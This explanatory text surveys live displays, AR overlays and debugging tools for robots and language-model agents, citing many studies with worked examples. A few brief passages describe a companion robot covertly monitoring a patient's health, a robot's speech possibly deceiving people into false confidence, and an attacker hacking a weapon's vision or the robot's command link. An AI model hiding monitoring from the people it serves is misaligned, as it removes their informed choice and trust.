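An average can hide the one robot that needs help. If 99 robots have 80 per cent battery and one is flat, the average is 79.2 per cent. The overview should also show the lowest value and a count of robots by drive, for example 94 roaming, five avoiding obstacles and one protecting its motors. The operator would then see at once that one robot had stopped, and could open its plan.

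*Visualizing and Debugging Complex Multi-Agent Soccer Scenes in Real Time* (Stoecker and Visser, 2013) describes RoboViz, a program that shows a robot football match in 3D as it is played. Every player can draw in the scene, and the user filters the drawings. If each player marked where it estimated the ball to be, a developer could see straight away that two estimates differed. The difference would be much harder to find in a table of the same coordinates.

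Some people care about only one agent in the crowd. Scerri, Hickmott and Padgham (2012) worked on a simulation of a bushfire evacuation and learned that, for it to raise awareness in a community, each person would have to be able to find "their" agent and examine how it made its decisions. Someone who wants to know why the agent from their own street left too late would need more than an overview of the crowd.

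### Graph, text or speech

Wortham and Theodorou planned to test graphics, text and speech, each either on the robot itself or on a separate device.

A graph has the advantage of showing inactive drives as well as active ones. Someone who sees Roam lit can see five other drives that are not, and where they rank. Theodorou and colleagues thought a plan with blinking elements would be self-explanatory and easy to follow, even for less technical users. Wortham and colleagues were less sure, and suggested that other forms might suit people unfamiliar with reactive plans. One possibility was to generate sentences from the plan, but this works only if the plan contains enough information for an explanation. The label "Emergency Avoid" does not include the reason the robot reverses, so somebody has to write down that an obstacle is near one of its corners.

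Text takes up little space and can give the reason directly, but people have to look away from the robot to read it. Mounting a screen on the robot helps, but can worsen people's impression of the robot. In *GenComUI* (2025), which tested computer-generated pictures as an aid to talking with a robot, some participants described the robot as "more like a moving tablet". The Bath group later tried using a phone to draw the plan over the camera's view of the robot.

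Speech leaves people's eyes free and works where there is no screen. Its main weakness is slowness. At 150 words a minute, a five-word phrase takes two seconds, and R5 completes 16 plan cycles in that time. If three drives take over within one second and the robot announces each in turn, the last announcement starts at least three seconds late. A speaking robot therefore has to skip most events and drop any sentence that is out of date.

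Even so, *The Muttering Robot* (Wortham and Rogers, 2017) tested speech as an alternative for situations where a visual display is impractical, and found that people understood a robot significantly better when they heard it speak about the behaviour it was selecting. The improvement was comparable to that from the real-time display. The speech had no significant effect on people's emotional response, though it may have made their feelings slightly more positive.

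Reviewing his experiments in his doctoral thesis, Wortham reported that the talking robot made people much more confident that they understood its behaviour, but accuracy in his experiments never rose above 59 per cent, with or without speech. He wondered whether talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones. This is a serious concern for an operator's display, because an operator who is sure of a wrong explanation may not check it.

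The more recent *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) reports that people who shared control of a robot with its software rated visual feedback above auditory feedback, both for understanding the robot's plan and for trust (p = 0.001 for both). This doesn't contradict the finding from the muttering robot, since these were participants' own ratings and not a test of what they had understood. Given Wortham's finding about confidence, I would not treat such ratings as evidence of accurate understanding.

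*GenComUI* suggests combining pictures with voice. Participants in its study considered pictures essential for complex tasks, especially those involving spatial relationships, so it recommends using pictures selectively, depending on how complex the task is, and synchronizing them with the voice.

### Whether openness spoils a companion

The appeal of a companion robot may depend on people not thinking too much about how it works. In the argument Wortham and Theodorou set out, people feel accompanied by something when they attribute agency to it, meaning beliefs and desires of its own. If such a being pays attention to us, we must matter to its aims, which makes its attention valuable. But a robot that openly exists only to keep people company has no aims of its own, so its attention is worth nothing, and displaying its plan would make this obvious.

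They call this a hypothesis and raise an objection to it themselves. People know that a television has no agency, yet many find its presence companionable. The Bath experiments don't support the hypothesis either. The muttering robot lost none of its appeal, and in the group's small pilot study, people who saw ABOD3 were more likely to say that R5 was thinking. However, these people met the robot only briefly, and R5 searches for people rather than keeping them company. Somebody who lives with a companion robot for a year might react differently.

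Transparency can also make a robot more useful. Wortham and Theodorou cite a 2005 study by Breazeal and colleagues in which transparency reduced conflict when a person and a robot made errors in a joint task.

A robot's appearance can also affect how well a display works. When Wortham gave his robot a simple bee-like cover, people found it more likeable and more intelligent, and they understood it somewhat better, perhaps because they watched it more closely. But the cover also drew their attention away from the transparency measures, which then helped less.

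Wortham and Theodorou mention a harder case, a robot that keeps a patient company while covertly monitoring their health. An accurate display would reveal the monitoring, and the patient might then switch the robot off. That would make the robot less useful to the clinic, but only because the display had given the patient a choice.

### What the feed gives away

Even a display limited to drives can reveal private information. Suppose R5 patrols a house and its log shows that Detect Human succeeds until eight each morning and then not again until six in the evening. Anyone who can read the log can tell when the house is empty, even without camera images. A language-model agent can expose private information more directly, because a tool result may contain someone's email, and a live view on an office wall would show it to everyone who walks past.

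The feed can also help an attacker. Someone who can follow the priority of Sleep knows roughly when a patrolling robot will next shut down. R5's network link carries commands to the robot as well as reports from it, so an intruder on that link might be able to send commands too. Displays for the public should receive a filtered copy of the feed from the server, with no way to send anything back.

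To illustrate how the feed could be used to detect tampering, Theodorou and colleagues give the example of an autonomous weapon that targets friendly forces because somebody has hacked its vision system. Seeing the weapon's goals and actions might not be enough to reveal the hack, since it would still appear to be attacking a hostile target. The operator would need to see the camera image beside the classification. The feed is more useful when an attacker changes the plan itself, because the tree would show an unfamiliar drive or a new order of priorities. It doesn't help if the attacker can also falsify the reports.

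### Matching the display to the viewer

The table applies these choices to R5 and to language-model agents. The refresh rates are suggestions based on the examples above, not experimental results.

| User | Question | Content | Level of detail | Refresh rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot developer | Why did this drive run and not another? | Plan tree, timeline, sensor readings and the outcome of each check | Single actions and sensor values | Every plan cycle, plus slowed replay |
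| Developer of a language-model agent | What text came before this tool call? | Exact queries, responses and tool results | Full text of every step | At the start and end of each step |
| Operator of one agent | Do I need to step in? | Current drive or tool call, the reason for it, and whether the link is working | Drives or tool calls, with more on request | At every important change, with a link check each second |
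| Operator of many agents | Which one needs me? | Number of agents in each drive, lowest values, and a list of exceptions | The whole group, then one agent on request | Once a second, with urgent changes at once |
| Bystander | What is it doing, and can I walk past? | One short phrase or spoken sentence with a reason | The current drive, without housekeeping | At most every two seconds, except for urgent changes |
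| Accident investigator | What did the agent sense and select before the harm? | Stored trace, the plan in force at the time, and video | Everything on record | Replay at any speed |

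## Finding and fixing faults with a live view

Developers debug a robot or a language-model agent much as they debug any other program. They reproduce the fault, find the first wrong decision, form a hypothesis about its cause, change one thing and run the agent again. A live view helps most with finding that decision, which may come long before anyone notices the fault.

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes a run by a team of language-model agents in which the validation agent, at step 6, used an assumed price instead of the one the team had extracted. This error led the rest of the run towards failure. A developer who read only the last few steps might see agents working sensibly with a wrong number.

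A hypothesis about a fault has to be specific enough to test. *DoVer* (2025) describes a program that proposes and tests such hypotheses for language-model agents. It divides the log of a failed run into separate attempts, proposes a step or an agent that might be at fault, edits a message at that point and runs the agents again. It then compares the new run with the original, using both task success and a progress score. The progress score is useful because an edit can fix one fault and the run can still fail at a later one.

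### Two drives that cancel each other

Suppose R5 keeps rocking back and forth in front of a chair. This example is invented, but the drives come from R5's published plan. On ABOD3, both Roam and Emergency Avoid look permanently lit, so the developer can see which drives are competing but not how.

To reproduce the fault, the developer marks the positions of the chair and the robot on the floor. The developer also restarts R5 before each run so that the priority of Sleep always starts low. R5 gets stuck in 8 of 10 runs.

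The trace below lists each change of drive in one of those runs. The corner sensor's reading rises as the chair leg gets closer, and a reading of 600 or more releases Emergency Avoid.

| Time (s) | Drive that takes over | Corner sensor | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.0 | Emergency Avoid | 640 | 0° |
| 41.0 | Roam | 550 | 20° right |
| 42.0 | Emergency Avoid | 630 | 2° right |
| 43.0 | Roam | 560 | 21° right |
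| 44.0 | Emergency Avoid | 645 | 1° right |

Emergency Avoid turns R5 about 20 degrees to the right, and Roam steers it back. The decision at 40.0 seconds was correct because the chair leg was close. The first wrong decision came at 41.0 seconds, when the planner returned to Roam although the reading had only just fallen below 600.

Roam may steer back towards the chair because the ultrasonic range finder misses the chair's thin leg, making the space look open. The developer can test this explanation without changing the plan by putting a large cardboard box where the chair was. If R5 now steers away from the box, the explanation is probably right.

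It may be hard to make the range finder detect chair legs, but the releaser is easy to change. Once Emergency Avoid has started, the developer could keep it released until the reading falls below 300. R5 would then turn further before Roam took over, and would probably be past the leg by the time it steered back. The developer changes only this number and repeats the ten runs. If R5 still had an 80 per cent chance of getting stuck each time, the chance of it not getting stuck in any of the ten runs would be about one in ten million.

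The new releaser also needs a test in a narrow corridor. The walls there might keep the reading above 300, so Emergency Avoid would never end and R5 would never return to roaming.

Changing the priorities would be a mistake here. Roam's releaser holds whenever R5 is awake, so if Roam outranked Emergency Avoid, Emergency Avoid would never run. The rocking would stop, and a developer who checked only for rocking would think the change had worked, but R5 would push against the chair leg until the motor current triggered Protect Motors.

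Reordering priorities makes more sense when one drive stops another from running at all. Detect Human outranks Emergency Avoid in R5's plan, so R5 could back into a table while showing its lights to someone. Swapping the two drives would prevent this. However, a person standing close to R5 can also set off the corner sensors, so after the swap R5 would back away from many of the people whose presence it was trying to confirm. It might be better to keep the order and let Detect Human run only when the rear sensors are clear.

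### Asking a behaviour tree "why" and "why not"

In the example above, the developer had to find the wrong decision and work out what would have changed it. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) presents a program that automates this for behaviour trees. The program answers questions of the form "Why A and not B?", where A happened and B could have happened instead.

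While the tree runs, the program stores every change in the robot's variables, along with the status and chosen action of each node that runs. It also builds a causal model, a graph showing which values depend on which others. Much of this graph follows from the tree, since the rules for sequences and fallbacks determine which nodes run. A person has to supply the rest, including which variables each node reads and changes and how the variables affect one another.

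To answer a question, the program restores the stored values from the moment the question is about. It then changes one value that could have affected the decision, recalculates everything that depends on it, and checks whether B would have happened. It repeats this for every alternative value. If no single change leads to B, the program tries pairs of changes, then larger groups up to a set limit. Each change that leads to B becomes an answer.

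Suppose a robot's tree is a sequence of three parts: get the ball in view, get close to it, and grasp it. Someone asks why the robot did not grasp the ball. The stored values show that the ball was in view but not close, and that the action "approach ball" was still running. If the program changes "ball close" to true, the sequence reaches the grasp, so one answer is that the ball was not close. Changing the status of "approach ball" to success also leads to the grasp, so the program would also answer that the approach had not yet succeeded. Changing "ball in view" to false does not lead to the grasp, because the robot would start to search. The person could then ask why the ball was not close, and follow the cause back to earlier ticks.

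To test the program, Love and colleagues ran a tree twice, changing one starting variable between the runs. They then asked the program about the first difference in behaviour and checked whether its answers included the changed variable. On small, randomly generated trees, behaviour differed in 687 of 1,800 comparisons, and the program found the right variable in all 687. In a simulation of a robot that runs memory exercises, with a tree of 33 nodes and 26 variables, behaviour differed in 196 of 200 comparisons, and the program again found the right variable every time. It took about half a second on average and never more than 1.3 seconds.

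Love and colleagues gave the same information about the memory exercise to two language models, which found the changed variable in 6 to 53 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. The models also named variables that did not exist. But both models were small enough to run on a single desktop computer, and the researchers concede that a better-designed system of language models might do better.

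The program's perfect score shows only that the method works when the causal model is right. The search tries every single change and runs the robot's own decision functions to see the result, and the causal knowledge supplied for the memory exercise matched the rules of the simulation. On a real robot, someone may forget to list a variable that a node changes, and the program will then miss the answers that depend on it.

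The method also assumes that the same conditions always produce the same result, which is not true of tracks on a wet floor. A run counted as a success if the right variable appeared anywhere in the list of answers, which had up to 37 entries. Love and colleagues recognise that such lists need filtering, and they have not yet tested the answers on users.

Like a behaviour tree, R5's planner applies fixed rules to sensor readings, so a similar search should work. For the rocking fault, the answer would be: "Roam ran at 41.0 seconds because the corner sensor read 550. At 600 or more, Emergency Avoid would have continued."

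### AGDebugger: going back and editing a message

A language model has no short list of rules that a program could recalculate in this way. To find out what an agent would have done after a different message, a developer has to send that message and let the run continue.

For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), Epperson, Fourney and colleagues interviewed five developers at Microsoft who had worked with teams of agents. The developers usually saved all the messages to a text file and read it afterwards, although a single task could produce 50 to 100 messages or more. They wanted breakpoints and a way to return to the last point where the agents were making progress. Instead, they had to start from the beginning whenever they changed an agent's instructions, and the same error did not always recur.

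The researchers then built AGDebugger and tried it on Magentic-One, a team of five agents. One agent plans and delegates, and the others browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The team consistently failed two questions from GAIA, a set of test tasks for AI assistants. The first was how many at bats (turns at batting) the Yankee with the most walks had in the 1977 season. The second was which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 71 messages before getting the first question wrong and 90 before getting the second wrong.

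AGDebugger holds the messages in a queue, which the developer can run automatically or release one message at a time. It saves a checkpoint of each agent's state before any agent processes a new message, so the developer can go back to an earlier message, edit it and continue from there. For the web agent, the checkpoint includes the page's address and scroll position, but not the scripts running on the page or the data on the website's server, so a reset only puts the agents close to where they were.

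Each reset starts a new branch of the conversation, and an overview chart shows each branch as a column of small rectangles, one per message. The developer can colour the rectangles by message type, sender or recipient. Messages from before the reset appear fainter because the branches share them. The colours show, for example, if agents that kept browsing before an edit start writing code after it.

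Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger on 14 people in two groups. Six people each looked for errors in two failed runs, one with the full AGDebugger and one with a version that had no resets or overview chart. They had 15 minutes per run and spent about 10 minutes reading before they tried an edit. They described the errors equally well with both versions, though five of the six preferred the full one. For the baseball question, they noticed that the web agent misread the table of statistics, that its instructions left out steps such as sorting the table, and that the agents often gave the figures for a famous player instead of the correct player.

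The other eight people received a list of these errors and had 30 minutes to steer one failed run towards the right answer. They edited messages 24 times in total. Fourteen edits made the instructions more specific, five simplified them and five changed the plan. Only two of the eight got the right answer. One told the agents to write code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort the table first.

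Both had edited messages near the beginning of the conversation. Epperson and colleagues suggest that later edits may have less effect because the model also receives all the earlier messages and may give them more weight. Several people couldn't tell whether their edits had changed anything. One eventually added a line in capitals telling the agents not to summarise the whole page. Others gave the web agent several tasks in one message, which failed because the agent can do only one at a time.

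Participants rated resetting as the most useful feature, at 4.9 out of 5, but editing a message changes only one run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) treats going from diagnosis to fix as a separate part of debugging, and distinguishes correcting the current run from preventing the agent from repeating the mistake. Someone who finds that sorting the table helps still has to change the planning agent's permanent instructions and test the new instructions on other questions. None of the eight people changed an agent's configuration, apparently because they were afraid of breaking it.

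### AgentStepper: stepping through a coding agent

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a debugger for agents that write and repair software. The debugger shows a run as two conversations side by side, one between the agent's program and the language model and the other between the program and its tools. The developer can pause before or after each query and each tool call, and can edit the query, the model's response, the tool call or its result before continuing.

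The messages are long, so AgentStepper has a language model summarise each one in one sentence. It also saves the state of the code after every tool call and shows what changed, so a developer can see intermediate changes that the agent later overwrote or abandoned.

Hutter and Pradel connected AgentStepper to three existing agents by changing 39 to 42 lines of code in each. Few changes were needed because such agents usually send all their queries and tool calls through a few central functions. Developers also need time to understand the agent's code first, which the line count doesn't measure.

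They then tested it on twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates. Six used AgentStepper, and six read the agents' logs in an ordinary code editor. Each person had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which an agent was adding a feature to a personal finance program and got stuck repeating the same edit. Participants then had 12 minutes for each of two runs that had failed because of a bug in the agent's own program. In one, the agent could not apply its changes to the code, although the tool reported success. In the other, the agent could not connect to the container (an isolated environment for running software) where it was supposed to run its tests.

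AgentStepper made little difference to the answers about the finance program, with scores of 67 per cent against 64 per cent for the logs. Hutter and Pradel call these figures means in one place and medians in another. The difference in finding bugs was much larger. For each of the two bugs, three of the five people using AgentStepper found it, compared with one of the six using the logs. Hutter and Pradel excluded a sixth AgentStepper user from the bug results because that person already knew both agents.

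Hutter and Pradel report that the difference on the bug tasks was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, using the Mann-Whitney test, but this finding is fragile. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.04 if we pool the answers for both bugs and use the usual approximation. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives 0.07 for the pooled answers and 0.24 for either bug alone. Pooling also treats two answers from the same person as independent. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the benefit is large or small.

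The study also did not test stepping or live editing, because participants worked with recorded runs. Any help AgentStepper gave them came from the summaries and the display of code changes. This display was especially useful for the bug in which the tool reported success, because it showed that the code had not changed.

In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar result. They summarised runs of Magentic-One at three levels: the overall plan, the actions within it and the individual operations. Twelve developers each spent 20 minutes examining one failed run with these summaries and 20 minutes examining another with plain logs. The developers reported an average of 3.67 failures with the summaries and 2.25 without, and their confidence rose from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5 with the summaries.

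However, Sheng and colleagues had no independent list of the true failures, so some of the extra failures may not have been real. The three people who examined the same run agreed more often when they had the summaries, but that may be because they had seen the same highlighted steps. As with the talking robot, people's greater confidence does not show that they were more accurate.

In the AGDebugger study, the full tool did not improve people's descriptions of errors, which seems to conflict with these results. But people in both conditions could read the messages in a structured viewer, and the full version mainly added resets and an overview. Together, the three studies suggest that a clearer display helps people find faults and that resets are more useful for testing an explanation afterwards, though all three samples are too small to settle this.

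### When a summary leaves out the cause

AgentStepper's summaries focus on what is new in each message and leave out repeated text. This keeps them short, but the repeated text may contain the cause of a fault. For example, if an agent's standing instructions name the wrong folder, the summaries may never mention the folder because the instructions appear in every query. The developer would then see only sensible steps that fail.

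A summary can also repeat a false statement. If a tool reports that it has applied a change when it has not, an accurate one-sentence summary of its report is "The tool applied the change." A developer needs to compare the summary with the code.

*DiLLS* also uses a language model to fill in information missing from the logs, such as why the agents revised a plan. These reasons may be wrong in the same way that an agent's own explanations can be. Summaries are best for choosing which steps to examine. Before changing anything, the developer should read the full text of the suspected step and the one before it.

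### When a pause or a reset changes the situation

A programmer can usually pause an ordinary program without affecting it, but a robot's surroundings keep changing. If a breakpoint pauses R5's planner just as the motor current passes the threshold for Protect Motors, the motors have to stop too, or R5 would keep driving without a planner. The current then falls, so when the planner resumes and checks its readings, the releaser no longer holds. Roam runs instead, and the developer misses the fault they wanted to see.

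During a pause, a person may also walk away from the heat sensor, or the priority of Sleep may keep climbing if it depends on the clock. Pausing a walking robot mid-step could make it fall over. It is therefore usually better to let a real robot finish the run and then step through the trace, and to use breakpoints in a simulator or when the robot is already standing still.

Pauses affect software agents too. A login may expire, or a website may change its prices, while the developer is reading. Resetting an agent can also cause problems. AGDebugger can restore an agent's state but can't take back an email the agent has sent, so if the developer resets the agent to a point before the email, it may send another. Epperson and colleagues recommend extra checks before irreversible actions. While debugging, a developer can also replace the email tool with a stand-in that only records the message.

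In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a replay system that avoids some of these problems. It restarts the agents, but whenever they query the model or call a tool, it returns the result stored from the original run. If a new request differs from the stored one, the system stops. At the step the developer wants to change, it switches back to the real model and tools. The agents therefore don't repeat their earlier actions in the outside world, although the developer still has to restore anything those actions changed.

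### When a rerun succeeds by chance

Even without any edits, the same agent can fail on one run and succeed on the next. Luan and colleagues measured this on 536 failed runs, most of them on web tasks, from three systems of cooperating agents. They set the language model's temperature, which controls how random its responses are, to zero, but a complete rerun still reproduced the same failure only 68 per cent of the time. Replaying the stored results up to a chosen step raised the rate to 81 per cent.

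In 41 per cent of cases, all three complete reruns reproduced the failure. If every failure had the same 68 per cent chance of recurring in each rerun, the figure would be about 31 per cent (0.68³). Some faults therefore cause failures much more consistently than others, and a developer should find out early which kind they have.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 per cent of runs. If a developer edits its instructions and the next run succeeds, this is weak evidence that the edit helped, because the agent would succeed 30 per cent of the time even if the edit did nothing. Three successes in a row are much better evidence, because they would occur only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³) if the edit had no effect.

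This calculation assumes that the developer knows the original success rate. If the 30 per cent comes from three successes in ten runs, the true rate could easily be 50 per cent, and three successes in a row would then occur by chance 12.5 per cent of the time.

Trying many edits makes lucky successes more likely. Suppose the agent succeeds in 30 per cent of runs. If a developer tries five useless edits and runs the agent once after each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. With ten useless edits and three runs after each, there is still a 24 per cent chance that at least one edit will be followed by three successes. The developer should therefore test any edit that seems to work again on new runs.

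The same problem affects the two correct answers in the AGDebugger study. Magentic-One consistently failed those questions, so its chance of success was low, but the exact chance matters. If each of the 24 edits led to one complete run and had no effect, agents with a 5 per cent chance of success would succeed at least twice about a third of the time. With a 1 per cent chance, they would do so only about 2 per cent of the time.

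A fairer test compares many runs with and without the edit. If the agent succeeds in 6 of 20 runs without it and 14 of 20 with it, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the edit probably helped. If the agent succeeds in only 10 of 20 with the edit, the p-value is about 0.33, and the developer can't rule out chance. To detect a true rise in the success rate from 30 to 50 per cent four times out of five, a developer would need more than 90 runs of each version. Starting from a checkpoint shortens these runs. If the edit is at message 60 of a 71-message run, each rerun may need only about a dozen new messages.

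Luan and colleagues also compared ways of repairing the 536 failures. Rerunning the whole task, with or without feedback on the failed answer, repaired at most 6.9 per cent of them in up to three attempts. Replaying the run up to a suspicious step and changing the agent's instructions there repaired 20.15 per cent in a single attempt. Chance still affects what happens after the edit, but luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because this method repaired more failures with fewer attempts.

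## Placing the display on the robot with augmented reality

Someone who watches R5 and ABOD3 together has to look back and forth between the floor and a laptop, and can miss a short event in either place. Augmented reality (AR) draws computer graphics over a view of the real scene, so information appears beside what it describes. The name of the active drive can appear next to the robot, and a distance reading can appear on the stretch of floor the robot measured.

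The robot also doesn't need its own display. R5 has none, and Wortham and colleagues point out that developers would have to make a custom version of ABOD3 for each system even if the robots had built-in screens.

### Drawing the robot's view over the real one

Researchers at the University of Auckland began using AR to debug robots about twenty years ago. *Developer-oriented Visualisation of a Robot Program* (Collett, 2005) lists some of the difficulties of debugging a robot. Its surroundings change unexpectedly, so a fault may not recur, and the robot moves away from the programmer trying to inspect it.

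A year later, Collett and MacDonald (2006), in *Developer oriented visualisation of a robot program*, proposed drawing the robot's data over the real scene. Their examples were laser scans, the path the robot had taken, the paths it might take next, and statistics about its estimate of its own position.

A robot acts on its sensor readings, so a developer needs to see where these differ from the room. *Augmented reality visualisation for mobile robot developers* (2007), Collett's doctoral thesis, treats this as one of the main differences between debugging a robot and debugging other software. In the invented fault, R5 rocked in front of a chair because its range finder missed the chair's thin leg. A reading of 1.8 metres looks plausible on a laptop, but if it were drawn as a line on the floor, the line would run through the chair leg and the developer would see the mistake at once.

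Collett and MacDonald's later paper, *An Augmented Reality Debugging System for Mobile Robot Software Engineers* (2010), describes the developer as seeing the world as the robot does, including the gaps in its view. *A Mixed Reality Approach to Human-Robot Interaction* (2006), from an early project at the University of Calgary, put more emphasis on the robot's "thoughts". It proposed techniques called thought crumbs and bubblegrams, which would let people interact with those thoughts in the space they shared with the robot.

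### How ABOD3-AR finds the robot

In *Robots That Make Sense*, Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham (2019) put ABOD3's plan display on a phone with an Android app called ABOD3-AR. Android apps and ABOD3 both use Java, so the researchers could reuse some of ABOD3's code. At the time, the app could display only plans for Instinct, R5's planner.

The phones get R5's reports from the Instinct Server, so using more phones adds no work for R5's small processor. However, the server has no information about where each phone is pointing, so each phone has to find the robot in its own camera image.

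The user first stretches a yellow rectangle over the robot on the screen. The app replaces the rectangle with a point at its centre, draws the plan beside the robot and connects the plan to that point. It then has to keep the point on the robot as the robot and the phone move. Searching a small region of the picture is faster than searching all of it, which matters on a phone.

The researchers considered using the tracking built into Google's AR software or writing their own. They chose BoofCV, an existing image-processing library, and narrowed its trackers down to two.

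The Track-Learning-Detect (TLD) tracker follows the robot from one frame to the next while a separate detector searches for every appearance of the robot seen so far. If the tracker drifts onto something else, the detector can correct it. A learning step estimates the detector's errors and updates it to avoid them. This should help TLD find R5 again after a visitor walks in front of it. But TLD needs a lot of memory, and the app crashed on older phones.

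The circulant matrices tracker stores only one description of the robot, which it updates as the robot's appearance changes. In each frame, it compares this description with the picture at every position near the robot's last location and picks the best match. A circulant matrix is a table in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. The shifted copies of an image patch have the same structure, so the tracker can compare them all at once with a Fourier transform.

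This greatly reduces the computation. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 pixels and 4,096 possible shifts, so comparing the shifts one by one takes nearly 17 million multiplications. A fast Fourier transform of the patch takes about 49,000 steps (4,096 × log₂ 4,096), and the tracker needs only a few such transforms per frame.

Rotsidis and colleagues chose the circulant tracker, which followed the robot reliably in informal laboratory tests. It was a sensible choice for a phone, but it assumes that the target has a fixed size in the image. If R5 moves from one metre away to two, its image shrinks to half the width and half the height, leaving three-quarters of the rectangle as background. If a visitor blocks the view, the tracker may start following the visitor's shoe instead. The phone would then show the correct drives beside the wrong object until the user drew a new rectangle.

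BoofCV's standard version of this tracker does not accept colour pictures, so the app averages the red, green and blue values of each pixel to make a grey copy for the tracker and shows the user the original colour frame. Averaging can remove useful contrast. For example, a red of (150, 0, 0) and a green of (0, 150, 0) both become a grey of 50, so a red robot could blend into a green mat. The app also fixes the camera at 640 by 480 pixels, which is less than a sixth of the pixels in a full high-definition picture.

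### Fitting the plan on a phone

When Rotsidis and colleagues designed ABOD3-AR, few phones had screens larger than 15 cm, and the plan had to share the screen with the image of the robot. ABOD3 shows the whole plan until the user hides parts of it, but ABOD3-AR starts with only the high-level elements. It lists the drives in ascending order of priority number, with the number beside each name. Elements light up and fade as in ABOD3.

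Tapping an element opens the part of the plan below it and hides the other elements at its level to make room. Developers can also display the server's messages as plain text. Rotsidis and colleagues added this option because an earlier study found that technical users of AR wanted more low-level detail than beginners did.

Hiding the other elements saves space, but it can also hide an interruption. If a developer opens Roam to watch the steering and R5 then backs away from a chair, Roam's steps go dark and nothing in the tree shows that Emergency Avoid has taken over. Always showing the name of the current drive on screen would solve this and take only one line.

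### Phone, headset or projector

ABOD3-AR's tracker returns only the robot's position on the screen. That is enough to place a label, but drawing a path on the floor also requires the robot's position in the room. AR headsets continuously measure their own position, which makes such graphics easier, and phones can measure theirs with other software.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction*, Tornberg, Torck and colleagues (2026) note that a phone occupies the user's hands and projectors can draw only on surfaces. A headset leaves the hands free and shows each eye a slightly different picture, so the wearer can judge depth.

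The table compares the three. For headsets, it uses Microsoft's HoloLens 2 and Meta's Quest 3, which several recent studies used.

| | Phone | Headset | Projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Nothing extra for most people | About $500 for a Quest 3 and $3,500 for a HoloLens 2 when they went on sale | Depends on the room, plus installation |
| Free hands | One at most | Both, unless the system uses hand controllers | Both |
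| Field of view | A 15 cm screen held 40 cm away fills about 19° of the user's view | Graphics fill 43° by 29° on a HoloLens 2, and more on a Quest 3 | The whole lit surface, but nothing above it |
| Viewers | One or two per phone | One per headset | Everyone nearby |
| Tracking | Has to find the robot in the picture or measure the phone's position | Measures its own position, but has to match the robot's map | Has to know the robot's position, but not the viewers' |

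A phone is probably the best choice for a bystander who meets R5 in a public hall, because people already carry one. A headset suits a worker who needs both hands, and a projector suits a fixed workbench with several people around it.

Some systems combine spatial augmented reality with a headset. In *Combining Spatial Augmented Reality Interface with Mixed Reality Head-mounted Display*, Bambušek added a HoloLens to ARTable, a workbench with its own AR interface. The headset showed workers a 3D animation of a program, with a spoken guide, so they knew what to expect before running it on the robot.

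### Putting graphics in the right place

A robot and a headset each measure positions from their own starting point, so the system has to convert one set of coordinates into the other. Fronk, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARTOO-DARTU*, did this for a HoloLens 2 and a small wheeled robot called TurtleBot 4. Both devices observed printed markers, and the system calculated the rotation R and the shift t that best matched the two sets of positions. In its basic form, the calculation minimises

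Σ ‖qᵢ − (R pᵢ + t)‖²

where pᵢ is the position of marker i on the robot's map and qᵢ is its position in the headset's coordinates. The headset can then draw any point p of the robot's path at R p + t.

A small error in the rotation shifts points more the farther they are from the centre of rotation. If R is wrong by two degrees, a point one metre from the centre is off by 3.5 cm and a point five metres away by 17 cm. ARTOO-DARTU calculates the conversion only once, so if the robot later loses track of its position on the map, the graphics will be wrong too.

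Wang, Kari and Abtahi (2026), in *Explainable OOHRI*, measured an average misalignment of 7.5 cm in their headset system, which takes about 13 seconds to recalibrate. In Tornberg and colleagues' system, the user lines up the robot's map with the room by hand. To allow for misalignment, the researchers also added a 7 cm margin around real surfaces when the robot planned its arm movements.

These errors are small for a label but can be serious for a path. A bystander who sees a thin line pass 15 cm from their foot may stay where they are, even though the robot is heading straight for them. The display should therefore draw the path at least as wide as the robot plus a margin for misalignment.

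### Graphics that block the view

ARTOO-DARTU is a system for warehouses, where people have to read labels while robots drive around them. It surrounds the robot with a virtual sphere 65 cm across. The sphere contains a thought bubble with messages about the robot's state and a screen that shows how long the current command will take. It also contains small icons that appear when relevant: a flame for heat, a battery, a WiFi symbol and a wrench for maintenance. Green spheres with arrows mark the planned path on the floor.

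These graphics can hide a label that the worker needs to read. Fronk and colleagues simulated a warehouse to estimate how often this might happen. With two robots, graphics blocked the worker's target label in about 0.1 per cent of frames. With ten robots, the figure was 0.4 per cent, counting only labels within the worker's field of view. That is only about a quarter of a second per minute, though the researchers call such obstructions frequent. The timing matters more than the average, because a label needs to be visible when the worker tries to read it.

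Their solution makes a graphic transparent when it covers too much of the text or objects behind it. The headset takes a picture without the graphics and calculates where each graphic would appear in it. A nearby computer then searches the picture for text and objects. If a graphic covers more than 30 per cent of any text or object, the headset makes the graphic fully transparent until it has moved at least 20 cm.

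To test this, 34 people directed the robot to 15 targets in a game. Ten targets were virtual monsters that the players could see. The other five were hidden in boxes, which the players had to identify by a printed label or an object on top. Some labels differed by only one character. The play area was 2.4 metres square, which made blocked views more likely than in a real warehouse. Graphics that blocked a player's view became transparent for half of the players and stayed visible for the rest.

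| Average time per target | Without robot indicators | With robot indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking graphics became transparent | 38.2 s | 31.8 s |
| Blocking graphics stayed visible | 35.5 s | 44.9 s |

The same indicators made one group faster and the other slower. The difference was largest for the boxes, which took 32.7 seconds on average with transparency and 57.9 seconds without it. The players were not warehouse workers, and 15 had never worn an AR headset, so the times may not carry over to a real warehouse. But they are good evidence that useful information can slow people down when displayed in the wrong place.

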